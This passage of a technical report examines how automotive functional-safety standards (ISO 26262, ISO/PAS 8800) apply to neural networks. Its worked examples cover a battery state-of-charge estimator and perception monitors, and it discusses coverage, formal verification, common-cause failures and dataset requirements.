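Perception systems are harder to monitor because they have no simple measurement comparable to cell voltage. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) proposes a method called the Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment (FAME). Engineers write a safety rule in a logic for signals that change over time, and a tool turns the rule into a small program. While the car drives, this program checks the network's inputs and outputs against the rule and triggers a safe response if the network breaks it.

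Yang and Wang tested FAME on YOLOv4, an object-detection network, in a driving simulator. Their rule covers any object that the network classifies as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead, and requires the network to detect it with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of frames. The monitor used less than 0.1 per cent of the network's computing time.

| Test | Runs | Runs in which the network failed | Result for the monitor |
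|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 100 | Not given as a count; 99 per cent reliability | No false alarms |
| Rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians | 100 | 31 | Detected 29 of the 31 failures |

In one run, low sun blinded the camera for about a second and a half, and the network stopped detecting a pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor raised an alarm because a nearby object had disappeared from the network's output. In the two runs where the monitor raised no alarm, the network had classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence.

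The detection rate of 93.5 per cent is based on 29 detections in only 31 failures, so the true miss rate could be as high as about 19 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Yang and Wang calculate that the false alarm rate could be as high as 3.6 per cent of runs. At that rate, a car that meets ten such situations a day would stop needlessly about every three days.

The way the researchers counted failures is a bigger problem. They logged a failure when the network's output broke the same rule that the monitor checks, so the result is weak evidence about dangers the rule leaves out. For example, if the network never detects a pedestrian, there is no object for the rule to apply to. The count is also hard to interpret because the two misclassifications lay outside the rule that was supposed to define a failure.

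To catch such cases, Yang and Wang suggest a further rule that the network must not label a pedestrian as a statue. Checking this rule requires information about which objects are actually pedestrians. A simulator provides that information, but a car on the road would need another source, such as a second sensor with its own detection software, and the monitor would no longer be simple.

Yang and Wang then argue that FAME fits ISO 26262's decomposition. They propose pairing a network responsible for an ASIL D function with a monitor that developers can verify to a lower level, such as ASIL B. Under the permitted splits, however, a B(D) monitor needs a B(D) partner, so developers would still have to build the network to ASIL B. Yang and Wang do not show that YOLOv4 could meet that level, and they propose the monitor because such networks are hard to verify.

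For the network to be QM(D), the monitor and whatever brings the car to a safe state would have to be D(D). This is consistent with a clause in Part 9, cited by FS Micro, that gives the safety mechanism the higher ASIL when developers split a requirement between it and a main function.

Even a D(D) monitor of this kind would not meet the definition of decomposition. It depends on the network's labels and confidence scores, so it cannot independently protect a pedestrian when the network is confidently wrong. The battery monitor comes closer to meeting it, because it can take a physical measurement without using the network. FAME is still useful as an additional safeguard, and the failures it records can help developers improve the network. An assessor should accept it for those uses and leave the network's ASIL unchanged.

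### Can two neural networks be independent?

A carmaker without a suitable monitor might train two networks and class each as B(D). The charging controller would use the higher of the two estimates, so it would overcharge the battery only if both were too low. Whether this helps depends on how often both networks are wrong at the same time.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the classic experiment on the same question for ordinary software in 1986, long before engineers asked it about networks. Programmers working separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification, and the researchers ran each program on a million test inputs. The programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Although the programmers had worked separately, they had gone wrong on the same difficult inputs.

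Separately trained networks can also share errors because they share training data or sensor readings. If two battery networks are trained on the same six discharge cycles, neither is trained on steady charging. If the laboratory's current sensor had a constant error when it produced the "true" values for training, both networks learn that error. Using a different architecture or random starting point does not fix gaps or mistakes in the data. In the car, both networks may also receive the same faulty sensor reading.

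The cost of a shared cause is easy to calculate. Suppose each network gives a dangerously low reading in one charging session in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail in

10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶, or one session in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each network's failures come from a cause that affects both. This is the idea behind the beta-factor model, one of the approaches that Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, cover in their teaching material. The chance that both fail is then

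0.1 × 10⁻³ + (0.9 × 10⁻³)² ≈ 10⁻⁴, or one session in 10,000.

The shared tenth makes joint failure about 100 times as likely. Even a small share dominates the result:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both networks fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 per cent | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 per cent | About 1 in 90,000 |
| 10 per cent | About 1 in 10,000 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 |

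The joint failure rate can reach the same figure without a common fault. If old cells charging in the cold account for 1 per cent of sessions, and each network fails in one in ten of these sessions and in no others, each still fails in one session in 1,000 overall. Even if their failures within the cold sessions are unrelated, both fail in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴ of all sessions. This is 100 times the 10⁻⁶ obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates, solely because both networks are less reliable in the same conditions.

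Using different types of sensor could reduce the overlap. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a perception system with a separate encoder for each type of sensor. Each encoder is a part of the network that turns raw data into an internal representation, which all the encoders share. If one sensor fails, the others continue to supply the shared representation. The paper compares the separation of the encoders with ISO 26262's requirement that redundant subsystems have no common cause failures.

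The implementation Kirchner and colleagues propose weakens that comparison. It projects the lidar data onto the camera's image plane, aligns it with the camera image and passes the fused data through a single image network. An error in the alignment or the network would affect both sensors' data. They report no measurements of shared errors and leave verifying independence to future work. The design may well cope better with a blinded camera, but it gives an assessor no basis for lowering an ASIL.

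Developers who want to claim that two networks are independent should measure how often both fail on the same case. They can run both on the same test cases and check how many of the first network's failures the second shares. If the first fails in 300 cases and the second fails in 30 of them, the overlap is about a tenth. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the overlap is at most 1 per cent would require the second network to get all 300 right. If the first network fails once in 1,000 sessions, collecting 300 failures takes about 300,000 separate sessions, and these must include the rare conditions in which both networks are likely to fail.

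Pairing the battery network with charge counting is more promising than pairing it with a second network. Charge counting's errors grow with the time since the last correction, while the network's errors depend on what its training data contained, so the two methods are less likely to fail in the same sessions. However, both use the same current sensor, and if it reads too low during charging, both estimates can be too low. The carmaker would still need a voltage limit with its own measuring circuit to stop the charging.

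## Applying the software rules to a neural network

If the monitor cannot take over the whole overcharging requirement, the battery network keeps part of it at ASIL C. The developers then have to follow Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers how to specify, write, review and test software. The committee wrote Part 6 for programs that people write, but people write only part of a deployed network.

The inference code multiplies the sensor readings by weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through fixed functions. Training produces the weights, which are stored as a file of numbers. Inference code is short and much the same for every network of its type, so whether an estimator is good or dangerous depends almost entirely on the weights. In an LSTM layer with 64 units and three inputs, each unit calculates four sums, and each sum needs a weight for every input and every unit, plus a constant.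 The layer therefore has 64 × 4 × (3 + 64 + 1) = 17,408 numbers.

### Which methods apply to the weights

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), of the University of Waterloo in Canada, reproduce the method tables of the 2011 edition in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*. For the battery network, the main methods apply as follows:

| Method | Inference code | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
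| Tracing requirements to software units | Yes | Only to the network as a whole |
| Design rules for source code | Yes | No |
| Walk-through and inspection | Yes | Only to check the file's format and version |
| Control-flow analysis | Yes | No |
| Data-flow analysis | Yes | Shows connections, but not their effect |
| Statement, branch and MC/DC coverage | Yes | No |
| Formal verification | Yes | Yes, for some properties of small networks |

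In a charge-counting program, a reviewer can trace the requirement for an accurate estimate to the line that divides by the battery's capacity. In the network, a reviewer can trace the function that calculates a curve to a design description of that curve, but cannot trace any particular function or weight to the requirement that the estimate be no more than five points too low.

Part 6 of ISO 26262 has ten design principles for source code, such as giving each function one entry and one exit, initialising variables and avoiding recursion, in which a function calls itself. Inference code can follow all of them. Even a recurrent network does not need recursion, because the program can repeat the same calculation in a loop. The weights contain no functions or variables, so the principles do not apply to them.

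In a walk-through or an inspection, people read the software and look for mistakes. They can review the inference code in an afternoon. With the weights, they can check that the file is the right version, has the right dimensions and contains no missing values, but they cannot tell whether a weight of 0.37 should have been 0.73. Following the arithmetic does not help much either, because one estimate takes about five million multiplications, and a reviewer who checked one per second without a break would need two months.

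Control-flow analysis examines the order in which a program runs its statements. The battery program runs the same calculation 300 times whatever the readings are, so the analysis will find few problems, and its result would be the same for any set of weights. Data-flow analysis follows values through the program. It can show that temperature influences the estimate, but not whether a colder battery moves the estimate in the right direction.

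### Full coverage from two tests

Coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. Statement coverage is the share of statements that ran, and branch coverage is the share of possible decision outcomes that occurred. MC/DC (modified condition/decision coverage) is stricter for decisions that combine several conditions, because the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

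A network with two internal units is enough to show the problem. Its inputs are voltage (v) and temperature (t), both scaled between zero and one, with t = 0 at 0 °C and t = 1 at 50 °C. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the true state of charge is 100 × v at every temperature. Training has produced this network:

first unit = v − 0.05, or 0 if that is negative

second unit = 0.3 − t, or 0 if that is negative

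estimate = 5 + 100 × first unit − 200 × second unit

The program makes one decision for each unit, which is whether to replace a negative value with zero. The developers run two tests and allow an error of five points:

| Case | v | t | First unit | Second unit | Estimate | True charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1, at 25 °C | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.75 | Negative, so 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Test 2, at 14.5 °C | 0.04 | 0.29 | Negative, so 0 | 0.01 | 3 | 4 |
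| Not tested, at 5 °C | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 40 | 80 |

Both tests pass. Together they run every statement and produce both outcomes of each decision. Since each decision has only one condition, they also achieve full MC/DC. If the program uses the same function for both units, as most would, the first test alone achieves this coverage. Yet at 5 °C the program estimates 40 per cent for a battery that is at 80 per cent, and a controller that relied on this estimate would overcharge the battery badly.

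The tests also give little information about the size of the faulty weight. If it were −400 instead of −200, the second test would give an estimate of 1, still within five points, and coverage would remain at 100 per cent, but the untested estimate would fall to zero.

Among the measures researchers have proposed for networks, Salay and Czarnecki mention neuron coverage, the share of units that at least one test activates. The two tests activate both units, so neuron coverage is also 100%. But it records only whether a unit was active, not how strongly, and the second test activates the faulty unit too weakly for the error to show. Testing every combination of active units would not solve this, and it would be impractical in a larger network, since 64 units that can each be on or off have up to 2⁶⁴ combinations, or about 18 billion billion.

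Full coverage is even easier to reach with the battery network, because an LSTM uses smooth functions instead of on-off decisions. A single test with 300 readings can run the whole inference program. An assessor should still ask for coverage because it can reveal code that no test has run, but should not treat it as evidence that the estimates are right.

### The Waterloo analyses of 2017 and 2018

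The Waterloo group analysed Part 6 of ISO 26262 twice, well before ISO/PAS 8800 existed. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) counted 75 techniques, 34 of which applied to individual software units. They judged that a developer could not use about 40 per cent of these 34 for a learned component, and could use the rest either unchanged or with adaptation.

Techniques that treat the software as a closed box, such as testing values at the edge of the permitted range, needed no change, but walk-throughs needed adapting. The rule against using one variable name for several purposes had no counterpart in a trained model. Most of the highly recommended techniques that still applied were for the lower ASILs, so the standard offered the least help with the most serious hazards.

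The 2018 report counted 83 methods. It included eight topics for coding guidelines, which would account for the difference. Salay and Czarnecki then asked how much of Part 6 survives if the developers lack a specification, and how much survives if they cannot interpret the implementation. They gave each method a weight of one if the standard recommends it and two if it highly recommends it, then calculated the usable share of the total weight, averaged over the four ASILs:

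| Situation | Usable verification methods | Usable testing methods |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 26% | 97% |

A pedestrian detector has both problems, because nobody can write down a complete definition of what a pedestrian looks like. The battery estimator is closer to the second row, because state of charge is a physical quantity and the developers can specify how far the estimate may be from the true value. Nearly all the testing methods therefore remain available for the estimator, but about three quarters of the reviews and analyses do not.

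These scores show which methods developers can carry out, not how much confidence the methods provide. The 97 per cent must have included the coverage measures, which missed a 40-point error in the example. Both analyses used the 2011 edition, so an assessor should check a current project against the 2018 edition rather than rely on these counts.

One of Salay and Czarnecki's proposals is still useful. It would require developers to assess whether an ordinary program could acceptably meet a safety requirement before using machine learning, and to use the program if it could. Charge counting with voltage correction is an obvious candidate for the battery. ISO 26262 contains no such rule, but an assessor can reasonably ask why the carmaker needs a network at ASIL C, especially if it wants to claim that parts of Part 6 don't apply.

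### What ISO/PAS 8800 has added

Annex C of ISO/PAS 8800, "ISO 26262 gap analysis for ML", is a seven-page comparison with two parts of ISO 26262:2018, Part 4 on system development and Part 6 on software development. In the August 2024 draft, most of the annex dealt with Part 6.

Annex C is informative, so it contains guidance but no requirements. An assessor can't fail a project for departing from it, but it also doesn't permit a developer to skip a Part 6 method. For each method that doesn't fit, the developer still has to use one of the two exceptions in Part 2 of ISO 26262.

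A developer's reason for not using a method will be more convincing if it starts from the method's purpose. Salay and colleagues recommended in 2017 that the standard express its requirements in terms of purpose. *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guide from the German electrical industry association ZVEI, similarly says that an assessor's main criteria are the objectives of each clause. The objective of software unit verification is to provide evidence that the units fulfil their requirements and contain no undesired functionality. The tiny network's false correction for cold is undesired functionality, even though every line of code is correct.

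A developer could therefore give the assessor a table like this one for the battery network:

| Part 6 method | Purpose | Substitute for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on variable names and program structure | Make the logic easy to understand | Use the simplest type of model that is accurate enough, and record why simpler ones were not |
| Inspection | Find mistakes by examining the logic | Plot the estimate against each input, and prove selected properties |
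| Branch coverage | Reveal untested behaviour | Test every combination of temperature, cell age and charging current |

The first substitute follows another of Salay and Czarnecki's proposals, that developers should have to justify any model that is harder to interpret than the task requires. The third uses a long-established software testing method that divides the possible inputs into groups and takes tests from each combination of groups.

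Annex F, three pages long and also informative, deals with how to identify software units in systems based on neural networks. This matters because Part 6 attaches its detailed design, unit tests and coverage to units. There are several ways to divide the battery network:

- **Each neuron is a unit.** The developers would have dozens of units and no requirement for any of them.
- **Each layer is a unit.** They could specify and test the layer's code, but still could not say what its weights should do.
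- **The whole trained network is a unit.** It has a requirement that they can test, but it is far too complex for anyone to review in the way Part 6 intends.

Salay and colleagues give a reason not to draw unit boundaries inside the network. Even if engineers could identify parts with distinct functions, these would be a by-product of training and could change arbitrarily with a slightly different training set. For the battery, the most workable division treats each function in the inference code as an ordinary unit and the trained network, with its weights, as one more. Part 6 then applies in full to the code, and the developers make exceptions only for the network.

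### Confidence in compilers and training frameworks

A compiler translates source code into instructions for the processor, and an error in that translation can make the program faulty even when the source code is correct. ISO 26262 therefore requires developers to examine the software tools they use. ZVEI describes the procedure in three steps.

The developers first rate the tool's impact. If a malfunction of the tool could neither introduce an error into a safety-related element nor hide one, the rating is TI1. Otherwise it is TI2. They then rate how likely they are to prevent or detect such a malfunction, from TD1 (high confidence) to TD3 (low confidence). The two ratings give the tool confidence level (TCL):

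| Impact | Detection | Tool confidence level | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | Any | TCL1 | None |
| TI2 | TD1 | TCL1 | None |
| TI2 | TD2 | TCL2 | Required |
| TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 | Required |

There are four ways to qualify a tool: experience from earlier use, evidence that the supplier followed a structured development process, development under a safety standard, and validation of the tool. Which are suitable depends on the confidence level and the ASIL.

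ZVEI's example is a tool that generates C code from a design model. If nobody checks the generated code, the tool is TCL3. If the developers fully verify the code with tests, reviews and static analysis, or generate it again with a second tool and compare the results, the tool is TCL1 and needs no qualification. Similarly, a compiler has an impact of TI2, but the developers can argue for TD1 if they thoroughly test the compiled program on the car's own processor. The rating applies to the whole process, so removing those tests later would invalidate it.

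A training framework, the software that calculates a network's weights from data, is harder to rate than a compiler. The rules of the programming language determine whether a compiler's output is correct, but a framework has no single correct output, because different random starting points lead to different weights that may be equally good. A fault in the framework may also not be obvious. For example, small errors in some of the corrections made during training could produce a network that works well at 25 °C and poorly in the cold.

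Clause 15 of ISO/PAS 8800 deals with this problem. It treats confidence in AI development frameworks separately from confidence in other tools that support the AI safety life cycle, and adds principles for training and evaluating models from data. Unlike Annexes C and F, the clause includes general requirements. ISO says the specification adapts its approach to AI frameworks from ISO/IEC TR 5469, which defines the three technology classes.

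Under the ISO 26262 ratings, a framework clearly has an impact of TI2. For faults that show only in rare conditions, TD2 or TD3 is a more realistic detection rating than TD1, so the developers should expect to qualify the framework. A developer might claim TD1 because tests of the finished network would reveal any fault in training, but in ZVEI's example TD1 depended on full verification of the generated code, and nobody can fully verify the weights.

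The developers can do better with steps that have a correct answer, such as converting the trained network to run in the car. Suppose the framework stores the weights of the LSTM's four internal sums in one order and the conversion program reads them in another. The converted network will run without an error message but give wrong estimates. To catch this, the developers can run the same 10,000 sequences through the original and converted networks and compare the results. The second calculation has the same role as ZVEI's second code generator. If the original network counts as the design model, this test is a close equivalent of Part 6's comparison of a design model with its code, which Salay and Czarnecki judged inapplicable to machine learning.

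The script that calculates the test error also needs checking, because a mistake in it could make a dangerous network look safe. An independent engineer can write a second script in a day and check that both give the same figures.

### A fixed program that nobody can read

Most deployed neural networks are predictable in the literal sense, although people often object that ISO 26262 cannot apply to them because they are unpredictable. Once training ends and the developers freeze the weights, the battery network is a fixed formula. It keeps nothing from one set of 300 readings to the next, so the same 300 readings always give the same percentage. If a test fails, an engineer can repeat it and examine every intermediate value.

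Small exceptions come from the hardware. Computers round as they calculate, so the order of operations can change the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A processor that adds numbers in parallel may change the order from one run to the next. The developers can avoid this by fixing the order, or they can measure the differences and include them in the error margin.

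People call a network unpredictable because they cannot tell from its weights how it will respond to untested readings. In ordinary software, a requirement leads to a design and then to lines of code that a reviewer can compare with the requirement. Salay and colleagues explain that a safety argument relies on this chain to connect the program's behaviour to the hazards. The battery network also starts from a readable requirement, but the result is 17,408 numbers that a reviewer cannot compare with it in the same way.

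Those numbers are unreadable because the network is so large. A reader can see from the two-unit network's formula that it subtracts up to 60 points in the cold, and an engineer who knows that the voltage needs no such correction would find the fault at once. The objection is therefore much weaker for a very small network, or for one that engineers can analyse by other means.

Skoglund and colleagues argue that neither inspection nor formal methods can establish whether most AI models meet their safety requirements. They are right about inspection for a network of this size, but their claim about formal methods is too broad.

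### Proving that an estimate stays within bounds

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has some property for every input in a given range, including untested ones. Part 6 of ISO 26262 lists it as a method, so an assessor already knows how to use a proof about the network's weights as evidence.

The two-unit network shows how such a proof works. For voltages from 0.79 to 0.81 and temperatures from 20 to 30 °C (t from 0.4 to 0.6), the first unit is between 0.74 and 0.76, and the second is always zero because 0.3 − t is negative. A few lines of arithmetic therefore prove that the estimate is between 79 and 81 for all of the infinitely many inputs in these ranges. If the temperature can be anything from 0 to 50 °C, the second unit ranges from 0 to 0.3 and the estimate can be as low as 79 − 60 = 19, which reveals the fault that full coverage missed.

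Two years before Skoglund and colleagues published their case study, Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023) applied a more advanced version of this method to a network that estimates the state of charge of a lithium-ion battery. In *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, they let the sensor readings vary within a band around recorded values, calculated the full range of estimates that could result, and checked whether that range stayed within permitted limits. The band can apply to one reading or to all of them, and to one sensor or several. A proof for all voltage readings would also cover a voltage sensor with a small constant error.

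Pal and colleagues use two scores. The first counts only the moments when every possible estimate is within the limits, while the second also gives credit for partial overlap. If the possible estimates run from 70 to 80 and the limits are 75 and 85, the second score gives 50 per cent credit for that moment, although some of the possible estimates are dangerously low. Pal and colleagues recommend the first score for applications that need a conservative approach, and an assessor of the battery estimator should require it.

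Recurrent networks are harder to verify than the two-unit example suggests. Calculating the exact range soon takes too much computation, so verification tools enclose each curve or kink between two straight lines. Suppose a unit replaces negative values with zero and its sum can be anywhere from −1 to 1. The lower line is half the sum, and the upper line is half the sum plus 0.5. When the sum is 0, the true result is 0, but the lines allow anything up to 0.5. In a recurrent network, this extra range carries into the next step and grows. After enough steps, the calculated range may be so wide that the proof fails even if the network is safe.

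Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, reduce the slack by dividing a unit's range in two and proving each half separately. Each further division can double the number of cases, so their method divides only the units that appear to affect the result most. They tested it on networks that classify images and pen strokes, where the aim was to prove that a small disturbance could not change the answer. For each of 50 images, they increased the disturbance until the simpler method failed, then tried their own method at that level. Adding up their results for LSTMs with 4, 8, 16 and 32 units gives:

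| Steps in the sequence | Cases in which the simpler method failed | Cases that the new method then proved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127 | 70 (55%) |
| 2 | 176 | 112 (64%) |
| 4 | 200 | 89 (45%) |
| 7 | 200 | 42 (21%) |

A failure in this table does not mean that the network was unsafe, and the simpler method may have succeeded with a smaller disturbance. But the benefit of the new method falls sharply between two steps and seven. Lin and Hong also tested plain recurrent networks, which are simpler than LSTMs, with up to 128 units and 45 steps. At 45 steps, their method proved 57 of 400 cases in which the simpler method had failed.

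The largest LSTM in these tests had 32 units and seven steps, whereas the battery network takes 300 steps, about 43 times as many. This is only one study, and other tools may handle larger networks. Until a developer produces a proof for the actual estimator, an assessor should assume that proofs are realistic only for small disturbances around recorded readings, in an LSTM with a few dozen units and fewer than ten steps.

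A carmaker that wants a proof could design a smaller network that takes seven averages of about 43 readings each instead of 300 individual readings. This network might be less accurate, and the averages would hide short current peaks, so the developers would have to weigh these drawbacks against what they could then prove.

No verification tool can prove the most important requirement, that the estimate is close to the true state of charge, from the readings alone. The true charge is not among the network's inputs. If a new cell and an old one produced the same 300 readings at 80 and 92 per cent charge, no estimate could be within five points of both. A proof of robustness also says nothing about an error that was there from the start, so a network that was always 12 points too low could pass. Proofs are better suited to properties that involve only inputs and outputs:

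- the estimate always stays between 0 and 100;
- a voltage error of up to 1 per cent changes the estimate by no more than two points;
- a higher voltage, with everything else unchanged, never lowers the estimate.

Salay and Czarnecki use the term "partial specification" for a rule that must hold for every input but leaves the exact output open. A set of test cases cannot guarantee that the rule holds for every input.

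Networks too large for a proof can be checked with a weaker, statistical method. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a way to estimate what share of a network's internal states would violate a stated rule. In its example, the estimate is within five percentage points of the true share with 99.9 per cent confidence. Two of those five points allow for sampling error, and keeping the error within that limit takes about 10,400 random samples by the standard formula (Hoeffding's inequality).

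Five percentage points is far too coarse for the battery, where the illustrative limit was two dangerously low readings in ten million hours of unattended charging. The number of samples needed grows with the square of the precision, so reducing the sampling error from two percentage points to a hundredth of a point would take about 400 million samples. The result would still be a share of internal states, and the carmaker would need to find out how often the network enters those states during charging.

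## Collecting evidence from data, tests and injected faults

Since nobody can check the battery network by reading its weights, an assessor has to judge it by its training data and its behaviour in tests. Formal proofs can add evidence about a few properties of small networks. These kinds of evidence support different claims. For example, checking the dataset can reveal that it contains no data from cold cells, but only a test can show how large the network's errors are on such cells.

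### The dataset lifecycle

ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to define a lifecycle for their datasets, as Hawkins explains in the traffic-sign example for BSI. This lifecycle must cover gathering, creating, analysing, verifying, validating, managing and maintaining the data. Developers must be able to repeat these steps when the AI safety requirements change or the system shows weaknesses in service. They must also trace the dataset requirements to the AI safety requirements.

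*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset lifecycle as a V-model, which pairs each design step with a later check. Developers write the dataset requirements, design the dataset, then collect and label the data. Next they verify that the data meet the requirements and validate that the data suit the intended use. A battery dataset that includes every temperature and charging current listed in the requirements would pass verification. But it should fail validation if some drivers charge from solar panels, whose current varies with cloud cover, and the requirements omit that variation.

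ISO/PAS 8800 names nine safety properties for datasets: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Hawkins works with four criteria, which could lead to these requirements for the battery:

| Criterion | Question | Possible battery requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Do the data resemble what the car will receive? | All recordings come from the car's type of cell and measuring circuit |
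| Accuracy | Are the labels right? | The recorded state of charge is within one point of the true value |
| Balance | Are there enough examples of rare but important cases? | Aged cells supply as many recordings as new ones |
| Completeness | Do the data cover all the required conditions? | There are recordings for every permitted combination of temperature, age and current |

Accurate labels are hard to obtain because the "true" state of charge is itself calculated from the readings of a laboratory current sensor. In a cell that holds 3 ampere-hours, a constant error of 5 milliamperes over a 20-hour test adds up to 0.1 ampere-hours, or 3.3 percentage points, which is most of the five-point margin in the illustrative requirement for the estimator. The test results would not reveal this error if the same sensor produced the labels for both training and testing, so an assessor should ask for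 the sensor's calibration records.

The developers must also analyse the dataset for weaknesses that could lead to a violation of the AI safety requirements. Abbaspour and colleagues discuss one method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which analysts apply guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to the dataset. For the battery, "no" could point to missing charging sessions and "less" to a shortage of aged cells. "Wrong" could lead the analysts to ask which capacity the laboratory used for its labels. If it used 3 ampere-hours for every cell, a cell whose capacity has fallen to 2.4 ampere-hours would be labelled 80 per cent charged when it is full. The network would then learn to output 80 per cent for a full cell, the kind of reading that causes overcharging.

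Some dataset requirements are simple enough for a program to check. In one of Abbaspour and colleagues' examples, a dataset must contain at least 10,000 images, all of them annotated. A set of 11,000 images with only 9,500 annotated fails, which exposes a fault in the labelling process. But 10,000 annotated images of the same street would pass. A better requirement for the battery would be three charging sessions, each with a different cell, for every combination of five temperature bands, four age bands and four currents. That makes 240 sessions. The dataset behind Skoglund and colleagues' network has none of them because it contains no charging.

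### A UK function trained on German images

Hawkins's sign detector is for UK roads, but its data consist of about 52,000 images from German roads, divided into 43 classes of sign. The example sets five data requirements and describes how the developers met each one:

| Requirement | What the developers did | What an assessor should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Images represent those from the car's camera | Used a different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution | Does the car's camera have the same height, angle and lens? |
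| All signs are UK signs | Removed images of signs that the UK does not use | Which UK signs are missing? |
| Each box encloses the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Trained the labellers and checked random samples | How many errors did the checks find? |
| Every UK sign has the same number of images | Merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and left out surplus speed-limit signs | Does the car need to tell the merged signs apart? |
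| Images cover every viable combination of conditions | Added synthetic fog, glare and rain | Do the synthetic images resemble real ones? |

An assessor should challenge the choice of German roads most strongly. Removing German signs still leaves the data without British ones, and German traffic drives on the right, so signs appear against different backgrounds and often on the other side of the image. The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) describes a similar case, in which developers use data from US hospitals for a UK system. They should state how the populations, policies and equipment differ and how this affects the validity of the data. For the sign detector, an assessor should also require a test on images from UK roads.

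The completeness requirement is also harder to meet than it appears from the table. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage. That gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 if each of the 43 classes must appear in all of them. Some combinations are not viable, but 52,000 images still average less than one per combination before the developers add synthetic ones. The developers should therefore list the combinations that still have no images and explain why each gap is acceptable.

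The developers used simple mathematical models to create fog, and generative AI to create glare and rain. They checked random samples of the AI-generated images, but an image can look convincing and still differ from what a camera records. If the generator draws falling rain but no drops on the lens, a detector trained on its images could still fail in real rain. Testing on more images from the same generator would not reveal this problem. The verification data in the example also contain altered images, so an assessor should ask whether the same tools produced the training and verification images, and require a separate result for real rain.

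In the robustness tests, the selected network kept its required score up to a haze level of 0.5. Hawkins describes the aim as showing that the network spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, but the example lacks the human result needed for that comparison. Once the developers have established how haze levels correspond to real fog, they could show drivers the same images and compare how many signs the drivers and the network miss.

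To save time and computing costs, the developers started training from the weights of a network for an autonomous truck. Hawkins justifies this on the grounds that the driving scenes are similar. An assessor should ask which data produced those weights, because none of the five requirements applied to that outside data.

### Keeping verification data separate

Hawkins divides the data into three sets. The developers train the network on the development data and compare candidate models on internal test data. People who did not take part in development create the verification data, which they use to test the selected model.

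The York guidance explains why the developers must not know what the verification data contain. If they know which images the network gets wrong, they can train it on those images and remove the failures without making it better at similar images. The people who collect verification data also have a different task from the developers, which is to find realistic ways to make the model fail.

Separate teams can still end up with overlapping data. Abbaspour and colleagues call this leakage, which happens, for example, when successive frames of a video are split between the training and test sets. They also cite a study of two map datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, in which the training and test data often came from the same places. When researchers used different places for training and testing, measured performance dropped significantly.

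The battery network is especially prone to leakage because each input is a sequence of 300 readings. If the developers start a new sequence at every reading and then divide the sequences at random, a test sequence may share 299 of its 300 readings with a training sequence. Assigning each discharge cycle entirely to one set would prevent this overlap, but data from the same cell could still appear in both sets. Since the car will contain cells that were not used in training, the developers should test the network on such cells, preferably from another production batch.

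Repeated use also weakens a verification set. Suppose an inadequate network has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the developers submit 20 such networks and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. An assessor should ask how many versions the developers tried on the same data. When a network fails and is retrained, the verification team should supply fresh data.

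Hawkins's verification team added difficult images, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. These are good for finding failures, but the failure rate on them does not predict the rate on the road. For the same reason, the battery developers need a second test set that represents how people charge their cars before they can use the 3/n rule to demonstrate a limit on the failure rate.

### What each test can show

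Under ISO/PAS 8800, every test case for an AI component needs a pass/fail criterion. The developers have to test the components that can run alone and then the integrated AI system. They derive test cases with a suitable combination of the methods in Part 6 of ISO 26262, such as dividing inputs into groups and testing values at the edges of a range. Skoglund and colleagues suggest adding methods aimed specifically at AI:

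| Method | What it can show about the battery network | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical testing | How often the estimate is more than five points too low | Performance in conditions absent from the test data |
| Tests designed by experts | Performance in known difficulties, such as charging aged cells in the cold | Difficulties that nobody thought of |
| Gradient-based search | Which small changes to the readings lower the estimate most | Whether a real battery could produce them |
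| Sampling-based search | Where errors are concentrated | The overall error rate, unless the developers correct for uneven sampling |
| Cross-validation | Whether performance depends on which part of the data the developers trained on | Gaps that affect the whole dataset |
| Explainability techniques | Which readings influenced an estimate | Whether the estimate was right |
| Robustness testing | How disturbed readings change the estimate | Errors that occur with correct readings |

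An assessor should ask for at least one method that estimates how often errors occur and one that searches for unexpected errors. Statistical and expert-designed tests could both miss a combination of readings that neither the dataset nor the experts included.

### RISE's fault-injection experiment

Skoglund and colleagues tested robustness by injecting faults, which means inserting artificial errors and observing the effect. They ran the trained recurrent network on data from a public dataset on the LG 18650HG2, a cylindrical lithium-ion cell.

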